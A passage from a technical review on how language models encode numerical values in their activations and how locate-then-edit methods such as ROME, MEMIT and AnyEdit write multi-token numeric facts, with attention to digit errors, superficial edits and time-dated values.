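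Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, measured how precisely models represent a number's size by training a linear probe to predict its logarithm. In Mistral 7B, the probe's median error was 2.3% on short templated questions but 19% on numbers in scientific papers. They then used the predicted sizes to decide which of two numbers was larger. In every model they tried, accuracy was lower when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and no better than guessing when they differed by less than about 15%. A different probe, which predicted the result of the comparison rather than the two sizes, was right 93% to 99% of the time. The same models were right only 50% to 70% of the time when asked directly. The questions were unusual in mixing two notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, but the gap shows that a model's activations can contain information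 that it fails to use in its answer.

### How the codes fit together

| Code | What the test required | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One circle per digit | Recover all digits of unseen numbers up to 2,000 | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 91%, 92% |
| Waves, in embeddings | Identify unseen integers from 0 to 999 | Llama 3, Phi 4, OLMo 2 | Nearly 100%, except OLMo 2 32B |
| Waves, in ordinary text | Identify unseen integers in every layer | Six models from three families | Mostly over 90% |
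| Logarithmic scale, distances | Match differences between logarithms | Llama 3 8B, best layers | Rank correlation 0.93–0.96 |
| Logarithmic scale, linear probe | Predict a number's size | Mistral 7B | Median error 2.3% (templates), 19% (papers) |

These results are compatible because an activation has thousands of dimensions and each code uses only some of them. A logarithmic scale separates 88 from 880 but puts 880 and 881 very close together. Those two numbers are separated on the circle for the last digit, where 880 and 890 share a point. A model with both codes would represent a number's rough size and its exact digits. Kadlčík and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and Tegmark that found such a mixture in pretrained language models, where numbers lie along a helix. The position around the helix repeats, while the position along its length increases with the number.

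The code a model uses depends on the layer. Cacioli pushed activations along the direction of logarithmic size while the models compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, this moved the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a push in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random push. The difference between layers was smaller in Mistral, where the effects were 2.9 and 2.3 times that of a random push. The layer where a probe works best may therefore be the wrong place to intervene, although these effects are modest and a model could use size in ways that a push along one straight line would miss.

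### Finding an entity's value

All these experiments put a number in the prompt or asked for the result of a calculation. For a fact such as Karl Popper's birth year, the model has to supply the number from its weights. Heinzerling and Inui asked whether the model's activations represent such a value along a direction, and most later research on the question starts from their work.

In one study, researchers chose six common numeric properties in Wikidata and 1,000 well-known entities for each. They asked the model a question about each entity, such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?", and recorded the number it gave and the activation at the last token of the entity's name, about 30% of the way up the layers. They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, because they wanted to know what those answers depend on inside the model.

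They then applied PLS. Put the activations in a matrix X, with one row per entity, and the answers in a column Y. PLS finds a small number k of directions, the columns of a matrix W, such that the entities' positions along them vary together with the answers as strongly as possible. A weighted sum of these positions, with weights C, then predicts the answers:

$$\hat{Y} = XWC^\top$$

PCA would be the obvious alternative, but it ignores the answers and needs many more directions to predict them. Heinzerling and Inui measured the fit by the usual coefficient of determination,

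$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_e (y_e - \hat{y}_e)^2}{\sum_e (y_e - \bar{y})^2}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The table gives the best fit for each model, and the number of directions that Llama 2 13B needed to reach it.

| Property | Llama 2 13B | Directions | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
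| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Llama 2 13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so even 17 dimensions is very few, and two or three were enough to reach 80% of the best fit. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the entities, PLS found no relationship between the activations and the answers. The fit for elevation was poor in all four models.

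Predictions with a high R² can still have large errors. At an R² of 0.91, the typical error is 30% of the standard deviation of the values. If the birth years in the sample have a standard deviation of 100 years, for example, the prediction is typically off by about 30 years. This is accurate enough to tell an eighteenth-century composer from a living actor, but not to recover a birth year. At 0.79, the figure for population, the typical error is 46% of the standard deviation.

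### Shifting a value along a direction

Heinzerling and Inui next tested whether these directions affect the answer. They added a multiple α of one direction u to the activation h,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha u$$

and let the model continue. They did this in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the end of the name. The largest and smallest values of α came from the training entities. If the answer rises steadily with α, they call the representation monotonic.

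The table shows some of the results for Llama 2 13B, with α scaled to run from −1 to 1. The directions are numbered in the order PLS finds them. Zittau is a town in eastern Germany.

| α | Popper's birth year, first direction | Popper's birth year, fifth direction | Zittau's population, first direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
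| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0 (unedited) | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 | 40,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |

The answers mostly move the right way, but in jumps with plateaus between them. Popper's birth year jumps from 1902 to 1929 along both directions. Along the first, it also drops to 1619 for a while before rising back to 1888. Zittau's population jumps from 40,000 to 10 million, then to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui note that the last two match the populations of China and the whole Earth at some point in time, and suspect that the model defaults to numerals that were frequent in its training text. Tokenization may also contribute. The model also switches from digits to "million" and "billion",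 so the shift affects more than one token of the answer.

The score for each series is the rank correlation between α and the answer. Zittau's series scores 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, even though one of its answers gives the small town a population as large as the world's. The score depends only on the order of the answers, so a high score is evidence of a monotonic representation but doesn't show whether anyone could use α to get a chosen answer.

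On 100 new entities per property, the average correlation in Llama 2 13B was 0.85. Elevation reached 0.88 despite its poor fit, so a direction can control an answer well even when a probe predicts that answer badly. The paper also reports correlations of 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. These were probably calculated differently, because they are too low to be among the values behind the 0.85 average, which has a standard deviation of 0.07.

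Shifting one property also affected others. When the researchers moved an entity along the direction for one property and asked about another, the average correlation was 0.58 in Llama 2 13B. In Llama 2 7B it was 0.53, only slightly below the 0.65 for the property they meant to change. They suggest that the smaller model has one general direction from small to large, which it uses for whichever property the question asks about, and that the larger model adds more specific ones. Some of these effects may be legitimate. Shifting the birth year moved the death year with a correlation of 0.68, and someone born 50 years later would normally die later too. As with the boroughs of New York, it isn't clear whether to count the change as failed specificity or successful propagation.

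The study has other limits, most of which Heinzerling and Inui point out. It covers only popular entities and English questions, and they chose the layers and tokens after a quick search on birth years alone. Although the fits needed several directions, they moved along one at a time. They think using several at once might give finer control.

### Later work on entities

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether the same kind of direction affects how a model compares two entities. They gave Llama 3 8B questions such as "Was Cristiano born prior to Messi?", using only people whose birth years it could give correctly, and did the same for death years and latitudes. Using five directions, PLS predicted the entities' values from their activations in the comparison prompt, with an R² above 0.8. They then shifted the activation at the end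 of the second name along the first direction and counted how often the answer flipped.

For birth and death years, the model's answer flipped far more often after the edit than after a random shift of the activation. The effect was limited to roughly the first half of the layers, and Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern for birth years. For latitude, the advantage over a random shift was small, but the model's unedited answers were also close to guessing (56% correct). This extends Heinzerling and Inui's result from recalling a value to using it, and agrees with Cacioli's finding that early layers matter more for comparison. However, the score counts any change between yes and no, so it doesn't show that the model now places Messi's birth in a particular year, or even that the answer changed in the expected direction. Comparisons between different units may work differently.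 Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* that models seem to weigh the numeral and the unit as separate cues instead of converting exactly.

Population seems to be one of the harder properties to predict. In a second experiment, AlQuabeh and colleagues used PLS to predict birth years and populations that the model had answered correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the true birth years but only 0.63 with the true populations. The researchers think this is because populations are inconsistent across texts, since figures change, sources differ and many writers round them. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation for birth years was 0.03.

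The overlap between properties is also a general problem. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, studied four newer models, from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama 3.1 70B. They fitted PLS to one property and tested it on another, using 402 people and 777 places. In one case, the directions fitted to the year a person started working predicted birth years better than the directions fitted to birth years.

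Some overlap is natural, since larger places tend to have more people. To control for this, Takagi and colleagues calculated how well the directions for each property predict that property when the other is held constant, and how well they predict the other property when the first is held constant. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for population had a correlation above 0.7 with population and below 0.3 with area. The directions for area were much less specific, with a correlation below 0.6 with area and above 0.4 with population. They did not shift any activations, but their result suggests that doing so to change a city's area would tend to change its population as well, and that changing its population would affect its area less.

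Takagi and colleagues also found that, with only a name as input, such as "Texas", PLS could predict properties of the entity with an average correlation of 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B. Asking for the property raised this to 0.82, so much of the information is present before the model processes a question. When they put eight solved questions about other entities in front of the real one, the value in the activations moved towards the average of those unrelated answers. The models' written answers also moved that way, more in the smaller models than in the larger ones. If a weight edit gave a city a new population, other numbers in the prompt could presumably shift that value too.

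### Rough size and exact digits in an edit

The best place to shift an entity's value is close to where locate-then-edit methods change weights. Heinzerling and Inui got the strongest effect at the last token of the name and the token after it, between 20% and 40% of the way up the layers. Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, also traced facts to the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers. But ROME's edit is optimized to make the new string probable, and that objective doesn't require the edit to follow the activation direction for population. The edited model could write "8,804,190" for New York City while the activation at "City" stays the same along that direction or moves by an arbitrary amount.

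This might make little difference in the running example, because the new figure is only 5.6% higher than the old one. Yuchi and colleagues could not use predicted sizes to distinguish numbers that close, even when the numerals were printed in the prompt. The directions for entities are probably no more precise, so 8.3 million and 8.8 million are practically the same point. An edit that changed only the digits would leave the size associated with the city approximately correct, and comparisons with much larger or smaller cities should still be right. Comparisons with a threshold between the two values, such as 8.5 million, could go wrong. But if an edit multiplied Zittau's population by a hundred, the old associated size would contradict the new digits.

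Shifting along a direction can make a value larger or smaller, but no one has shown that it can set a chosen value. The smallest change in Zittau's series, from 40,000 to 25,000, is a factor of 1.6, whereas the New York edit requires a factor of 1.056. Popper's birth year sometimes moved by only a year or two, but the researchers could not choose the resulting year.

Of the studies covered here, one on arithmetic by Štefánik and colleagues came closest to setting an exact value. For each integer from 0 to 999, they calculated an artificial activation that their probe would decode as that integer. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, they blended the activation for the right answer into the model's own. At best this corrected 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. They chose the strength of the blend separately for each layer and operation to get the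 best result, and every answer was a single token. It is still unknown whether a city's name triggers a similar code for the exact digits of its population before the model starts to write them, because the experiments on digits and waves used numerals in the text and the results of sums, and those on entities tested only for order and size.

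## How an editing method writes a number of several tokens

Locate-then-edit methods encode an entire new number in one vector. After an edit to New York City's population, the model has to produce all five tokens 8 · , · 804 · , · 190 from what it computes at "City", the last token of the subject's name. ROME and MEMIT both find a vector that identifies the subject and a second vector that makes the model write the new number, then change the weights so that the first vector produces the second.

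### ROME

ROME changes one matrix, W, in one MLP block. The block expands its input, applies a nonlinear function to get a vector k, and multiplies k by W to get its output, v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory, in which k is a key that identifies the subject and v is a value that holds the information retrieved about it.

To find the key for New York City, ROME runs the model on short texts that end with the name and averages k at the last token:

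$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here s is the subject, "New York City", and each x_j is one of N = 50 random openings, 2 to 10 tokens long, that the model generated. The formula does not include the relation, so edits to the city's population and to its land area use the same key.

The second step looks for the value. ROME leaves the weights alone, replaces the block's output at "City" with a trial vector z, and adjusts z to lower this loss:

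$$L(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_{m:=z}(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

The subscript m:=z marks the model with the replaced output, and P without a subscript is the unedited model. The prompt p is "The population of New York City is", and o\* is 8,804,190. The first term is small when the model gives the new number a high probability. The second term, D_KL, measures how far the model's predictions have moved after the prompt p′, "New York City is a". It is meant to keep the model treating New York as a city. The vector z with the lowest loss becomes v\*.

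The last step solves for new weights Ŵ that turn k\* into exactly v\* and disturb the other stored pairs as little as possible:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. No list of these keys exists, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The numerator of Λ is the difference between the target value v\* and the value W currently gives for k\*. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and gives v\*.

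The formula also gives the edit's side effects. For any other key k, the output moves by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is large when k resembles k\*. If the key for Los Angeles resembles the key for New York, the output for Los Angeles moves by a fraction of the same shift. The model would not necessarily give Los Angeles a slightly larger population, because the loss does not require the shift to follow a direction of increasing size.

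### MEMIT

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer*, adapted the method to many facts at once. ROME requires the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT treats it as one more squared error to minimize, a difference that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies as the main one between the two objectives. In the notation of Park and Jo, the change to the weights is

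$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top (C + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the edited subjects, the columns of V₁ are the values they should produce, and R holds the differences between those values and the ones the keys currently produce. The method again estimates C from sample text, but this time multiplies it by a constant λ, which sets how strongly the edit protects old facts.

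For a single fact the formula simplifies, and the edited matrix moves the output only part of the way:

$$\Delta k_* = \frac{q}{1+q}\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad q = k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$$

With q = 9, for example, the output moves 90% of the way to v\*. This probably makes each new token slightly less likely, and the answer changes as soon as a different token becomes more likely in any position. There is no reason to expect a number 90% of the way from 8,336,817 to 8,804,190.

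MEMIT makes up for much of this shortfall by spreading the change over several layers. It first finds a shift δ for the running vector at the last of these layers, L, that makes the model write o\*. It then works upwards, and each layer l gets an even share of what is still missing:

$$R^{(l)} = \frac{\delta^{(l)}}{L - l + 1}$$

In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8, so layer 3 takes a sixth of the shift, layer 4 takes a fifth of the remainder, and layer 8 takes what is left. After each update, MEMIT recomputes the keys and the remaining gap δ⁽ˡ⁾. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites several recent studies that found this even split suboptimal. It also points out that existing methods usually optimize each edit's target separately, without considering whether the targets are compatible. If someone edited the populations of New York and its five boroughs in one batch, nothing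 in the procedure would make the borough figures add up to the city's total.

### A loss that ignores distance

In both methods the digits enter only through the probability of o\*. For a target of n tokens, the loss is a sum with one term per token:

$$-\log P(o^* \mid p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(o^*_i \mid p, o^*_1, \dots, o^*_{i-1})$$

Suppose that after the edit each of the five tokens in 8,804,190 has a probability of 0.9. The whole numeral has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A model that always picks the most likely next token would write it every time, but one that samples would write some other number in 41% of cases. For the whole numeral to reach 0.9, each token would need a probability of about 0.98. If the tokenizer split the numeral into nine tokens, one per character, and each had a probability of 0.9, the whole numeral's probability would be about 0.39.

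The loss takes no account of how far a wrong number is from the right one. Each of these answers differs from the target in one token:

| Answer instead of 8,804,190 | Wrong tokens | Error in people | Error in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,804,817 | 1 | 627 | 0.007 |
| 8,803,190 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 8,336,190 | 1 | 468,000 | 5.3 |
| 9,804,190 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 11.4 |

If the model gives 804 a probability of 0.1 at the third position, that position adds 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to the loss, whether the other 0.9 is on 803 or on 336. The gradient pushes each wrong token down in proportion to its probability, regardless of how close the token's number is to 804.

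A token loss doesn't prevent a model from learning magnitudes, since language models are pretrained with the same kind of loss and still develop internal directions for size. But in pretraining the model predicts a huge number of numerals in different contexts, where representing size presumably helps. An edit targets only one numeral, so any vector that produces its tokens is enough. This argument is based on the form of the loss, and none of the experiments below tests it.

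### What the vector at "City" has to carry

A left-to-right model computes its vectors at "City" before it writes any of the answer, and later tokens cannot change them. The same edited vector therefore has to work for all five predictions. At each step, attention at the current position can draw on "City" and the tokens written so far. The model has to predict 8 after "is", 804 after "8,", and 190 after "8,804,".

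The first tokens of a name make the rest much easier to predict. The first tokens of a number help only if the model has seen that exact number often enough to complete it. The census figure for New York may be common enough in the training text, but for a small town's new population, the first group of digits is almost no help in predicting the second. The edited vector has to supply every group, in the right order.

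The vector has thousands of dimensions, so it probably has room for a seven-digit number, which carries about 23 bits. The harder requirement is that later layers, which the edit doesn't change, must be able to extract the right group of digits at the right time. The methods also limit the norm of δ, and the limit is the same for longer numerals.

The old and new populations share the 8 and both commas, and it is unclear whether such overlap helps. Three of the five tokens are already probable before the edit, so the optimization can concentrate on 804 and 190. But the model used to write 336 after "8,", so the overlap could also make hybrids such as 8,336,190 more common. If the new value were 12,804,190, the first token would differ, and "12," would not cue the old digits. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for numerals, although a simple test would be to group targets of equal length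 by how many leading tokens they share with the old value.

### Success by target length

Park and Jo provide the most direct evidence on length. They compared ordinary left-to-right models with masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, most confident position first. They paired models of equal size, Llama 3 8B with LLaDA 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with Dream 7B, whose training started from Qwen2.5's weights. Tracing facts through all four models pointed to the MLP blocks in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject, though the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

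They then edited all four models with MEMIT. For the diffusion models, they appended one blank per target token and optimized δ so that the model predicted every token from the fully blank answer. Each score below is the percentage of edits, out of 200 facts from their KAMEL set, after which the model's own output contained the complete target.

| Tokens in target | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Dream | Dream, corrected |
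|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 100 | 92 | – | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 99 | 60 | 87 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 97 | 33 | 76 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 95 | 27 | 73 | 34 | 80 |

The same trend appears on CounterFact, though the samples of multi-token targets are very small. Out of 500 edits, Llama 3 got 482 of 487 single-token targets and 12 of 13 two-token targets right, and Qwen2.5 got every target of both lengths right. LLaDA got 443 of 481 single-token targets right, but only 7 of 12 with two tokens and 4 of 7 with three. Dream got 476 of 487 single-token targets and 10 of 13 two-token targets right.

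For the left-to-right models, the decline roughly matches what would happen if each token had a small, independent chance of failing. Llama 3's results for two, three and four tokens all correspond to a success rate of about 97% per token. If that rate held, an edit that writes a five-token numeral would succeed about 86% of the time.

That extrapolation is especially uncertain for numbers, because these averages mix names and numerals, from 18 relations for single-token targets and 34 or 35 for longer ones. Numerals alone could do worse, or better, since their commas are easy to predict. The model also stops writing at the length of the longer of the two objects, which hides anything it would have added. Left-to-right models do not always do this well. On 100 edits about popular entities from RippleEdits, most with objects of several tokens, Qwen2.5 passed the benchmark's check for a successful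 edit 99% of the time, but Llama 3 passed 44% of the time.

### Partly correct answers

Most of LLaDA's failed edits are partly correct. At least one target token was in its correct place in 74% of the failed edits with two-token targets and 60% of those with four-token targets. For example, when the target was "trance", split into "tr" and "ance", one output was "dance" and another was "trit".

A partly correct numeral is harder to notice than a mistake like "trit", or "dance" when the question is about music, because it is usually another plausible number. Someone who reads that New York has 8,336,190 people has no reason to suspect that the middle digits come from 2019 and the last three from 2020.

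Park and Jo traced the problem to the order in which LLaDA writes tokens. They took cases where it predicted every token correctly from the blank answer, then filled in the correct first token. In 33% of the two-token cases and 53% of the four-token cases, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong. The edit, which they had optimized on the blank answer, often stopped working once part of the answer was in place.

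The correction adds partly filled answers to the optimization. After a first step with all blanks, each step draws a random number of positions, fills them with the correct tokens, and adjusts δ to predict the rest. The formula for the weights stays the same. LLaDA's success on four-token targets rises from 27% to 73%, and Dream's from 34% to 80%. The correction also uses more optimization steps, four times as many for LLaDA, but this explains only a small part of the gain, since LLaDA reached just 39% with the same number of steps and only blank answers.

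Filling positions at random worked better than filling them from left to right, by 17 or 18 percentage points for LLaDA's three-token targets. The correction also helped two other methods. AlphaEdit, which restricts the change in weights to directions that stored facts do not use, rose from 34% to 91% on LLaDA's four-token targets. PMET, a MEMIT variant that also optimizes a shift in attention but keeps only the MLP part, rose from 57% to 67%. Accuracy on reworded questions also improved but stayed much lower. With the correction, LLaDA gave the four-token target for 36% of these questions and Dream for 60%.

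Left-to-right models avoid this mismatch because their loss conditions each token on the correct earlier ones. But the loss covers only the case where the model writes exactly the target tokens. If the edited model begins with "about" or "nearly 9", it continues from text that the edit was not optimized for. Whether it still produces the new digits is an open question, and scoring only as many tokens as the target contains would not show whether it does.

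### Editing in chunks

If one vector has trouble carrying a long answer, an obvious remedy is to use several. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, split the target into chunks Y₁, Y₂, …, Y_K and find a separate shift for each one:

$$\delta_k = \arg\min_{\delta} \; -\log P_{h_k + \delta}\,(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1})$$

X is the question, and h_k is the model's vector at the last token before chunk k. Each shift to h_k only has to make the model produce chunk k, given that the earlier chunks are correct. A single least-squares update then writes all the shifts into the weights, as in MEMIT.

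MEMIT and AlphaEdit perform much worse once the target exceeds about 30 tokens, while AnyEdit remains stable on a set with entries of up to 458 tokens. On UnKEBench, a collection of 1,000 false passages, the overlap between Llama 3's output and the target text rises from 30% with MEMIT to 93% with AnyEdit. The average edit takes 21 seconds instead of 16.

None of this shows that AnyEdit is better at numerals. The default chunk is 40 tokens for Llama 3 and 50 for Qwen2.5, so 8,804,190 fits into one chunk and still gets one vector. AnyEdit then differs from MEMIT only in placing that vector at the end of the question instead of the end of the subject's name. Jiang and colleagues found that smaller chunks give better results but take longer, so one could try a chunk for each group of digits. The shift for 190 would then depend on a vector computed after "8,804,", which might keep the groups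 in order but might also tie the last digits to that exact wording. On one set of passages, AnyEdit's overlap with the target already falls from 96% to about 46% when the question is reworded.

The 30-token threshold is more useful here because it suggests that a single vector can hold far more than a seven-digit number. But the score measures overlap between texts, so a passage with one wrong digit would score almost as high as an exact match.

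One of the paper's examples shows that an edit can score well and still produce a wrong number. The question asks for log_y(x⁴), given that log_x(y³) = 2. The correct answer is 6, because y³ = x² makes x⁴ equal to y⁶, but the dataset's worked solution contains an error and arrives at 3/8. After the AnyEdit edit, Qwen2.5 reproduces that solution almost word for word, including the 3/8. After the MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits, it writes its own derivation and gets 6. Jiang and colleagues present the first edit as a success and the other two as failures, which is correct by the definition of efficacy, because the edit was supposed to make the model write the dataset's solution.

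### A subject tied to a string

An edit might only tie a subject to a string, so that "New York City" leads to "8,804,190" whatever the question about the city. The ROME formulas allow this because the key identifies the city without the relation, and the only prompt that restrains the value is "New York City is a". The loss does not penalize the model for writing 8,804,190 after "The land area of New York City is". Meng and colleagues remarked that it was not hard for ROME to insert something the model could regurgitate.

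Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested the idea with negation. They made 2,000 edits per dataset with each of nine methods. One edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They then gave the model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and counted how often it still wrote "English". They also ran the reverse, editing with "is not English" and testing with "is". In a third test, the model had to judge the new fact true or false. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, in percent:

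| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked with "is" | Edited with "is", asked with "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked with "is" | New fact judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 60.9 |

A model that had learned the new fact should score low in the second and third columns of figures, but the edited model scores high there on the first three datasets. Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Both methods look for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, and neither favors changes that rely on the meaning of the input.

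The evidence does not fully support their conclusion that editing needs to be fundamentally rethought. They give no results for unedited models on the negated prompts, so some of the errors may come from a difficulty with "not" that the models had before editing. On Wiki-Counterfact, the target appears for 77.5% of the plain prompts but only 6.2% of the negated ones, yet they describe the methods as collapsing on all four datasets.

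The true-or-false results are also mixed. Liu and colleagues left out facts that the model labelled true both before and after the edit, so every "true" they counted was a changed answer. On three of the four datasets, Llama 3 changed its answer to "true" in more than 60% of cases, although the edit had never trained it to write "true". Qwen2.5 changed its answer much less often, in 37% of cases on CounterFact and 14% on Wiki-Counterfact. An edit that only linked a name to a string would not obviously produce the Llama results, unless the model labels a statement true because its last word has become easy to predict.

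In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that the old answer often survives an edit. They put text about the old answer in front of the prompt, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before a question whose edited answer was Donald Trump. When the added text was a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, Llama 3 8B reverted to that answer in 73% of cases after an AlphaEdit edit, 55% after ROME and 53% after MEMIT. These rates are a poor measure of how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which some edited model had reverted.

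In their analysis, the new answer still ranked ahead of the old one at the last token of the subject's name, where the methods make their change. The old answer came back through attention in later layers, which the edits had not touched. For a population, this suggests two untested risks. News reports often give the previous figure next to the new one, and an opening such as "up from 8,336,817" could bring the old number back. And when the old and new values share leading digits, the model repeats part of the old answer as soon as it writes "8,", which might act as a weak version of the same cue.

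Later work accepts much of the criticism. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, from November 2026, lists superficial editing as an unsolved problem of these methods and says that edits centred on the subject work poorly when the same subject has several relations. Park and Jo's RippleEdits results are consistent with this. After successful edits, Llama 3 correctly answered 65% of questions about other facts of the edited subject, and Qwen2.5 only 41%. Park and Jo give no scores from before the edits, so the edits may have done less damage than these scores suggest.

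The tests show that the words between the subject and the answer have some effect on an edited model's output, but often much less than they should. Those words matter more for a quantity than for a fact such as a person's mother tongue, because they can specify a year or a unit. "The population of New York City in 1950 was" and "The population of New York City, in millions, is" have the same subject as the edited prompt, but 8,804,190 is the wrong completion for both.

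## Values that change over time, and dates

A new population figure usually doesn't make the old one false, because each applies to a different date. A model that learns New York City's census count for April 2020 should keep the estimate for July 2019, so many numeric edits should add a value instead of replacing one.

Some updates add a value for a new date and also correct the value for an earlier one. The city planning department's 2026 release, for example, gave a new estimate for July 2025 and raised the earlier estimate for July 2024. If an editor added the 2025 figure but left the old one for 2024, the model's figures would imply that the city grew by about 107,000 people in a year, when it shrank by about 12,000 according to the revised estimates.

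For facts in general, *History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes correcting something a model learned wrongly from updating something that has changed in the world. It points out that editing methods replaced the old fact in both cases.

### How Wikidata dates a value

Wikidata stores populations for different years under one property and uses qualifiers to distinguish them. Its help pages describe "point in time" for a value measured on one date, and "start time" and "end time" for something that held over a period. Each statement also has a rank. Editors give the most current value the preferred rank and leave older ones at normal rank, and queries return the preferred value by default.

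Reducing Wikidata statements to plain triples removes their dates. A journal review of *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* explains that Wikidata's simplified "truthy" triples depend only on rank, and a statement gets one if no other statement outranks it. If the latest population figure has the preferred rank, these triples omit the earlier figures. If all the figures have the same rank, they all appear, and the triples don't show which is current.

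Another option is to put the date in the name of the relation. GPTKB, a database of triples that researchers extracted from a language model, has many such relations. The page for GPTKB's *hasPopulationAsOf* lists "populationAsOf2020" 11 times, "populationAsOf2020Census" 8 times and "populationAsOf2019" 3 times. This keeps the date but makes each year a separate relation, and the triples don't encode that 2019 comes before 2020.

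Yin and colleagues instead add two slots to the triple, (s, r, o, t_s, t_u), for the start and end of the period in which the fact holds. This works well for presidents, because the same person is in office throughout a term. It works less well for populations, because a census count holds for one day and the population between two counts usually differs from both.

### AToKe and METO

Yin and colleagues built AToKe, a benchmark that tests whether an edited model still knows the earlier fact. They took dated facts from YAGO, a knowledge base drawn largely from Wikipedia, and arranged them in chains such as Obama, Trump, Biden. They used the most recent fact GPT-J could recall as the starting point for each chain and added an invented future fact at the end, so there was always something new to teach. This left 8,820 chains. The dates are years and only label the facts, whose objects are entities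 such as people and clubs, not numbers.

An edit updates the model from one fact to the next in a chronological chain. The test questions then cover both the new and the old fact, using either explicit years or words such as "current" and "previous". Yin and colleagues also put the dates in the edit prompts for the existing methods, so those methods had the same information.

Their remedy, METO, edits the old fact along with the new one, each with its dates. It also edits the dates, for example by training the model to complete "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" with "2017 to 2021". The date edits have a numeric target, but none of the reported scores measures whether the model gives the right years. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy, in percent, after one edit per chain.

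| Method | New fact, with years | New fact, "current" | Old fact, with years | Old fact, "previous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 82 | 2 | 2 |
| ROME with METO | 100 | 79 | 20 | 16 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 75 | 2 | 1 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86 | 74 | 30 | 24 |
| MEND | 80 | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| MEND with METO | 83 | 25 | 30 | 30 |

Without METO, the edited models almost never gave the old fact, even when the question named its years. METO recovered it in up to 30% of cases, but lowered MEMIT's score on the new fact by 13 points. When Yin and colleagues made several edits along the same chain and asked about all the earlier facts, MEMIT answered 0.3% correctly on its own and 22% with METO.

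### Labels for years, months and days

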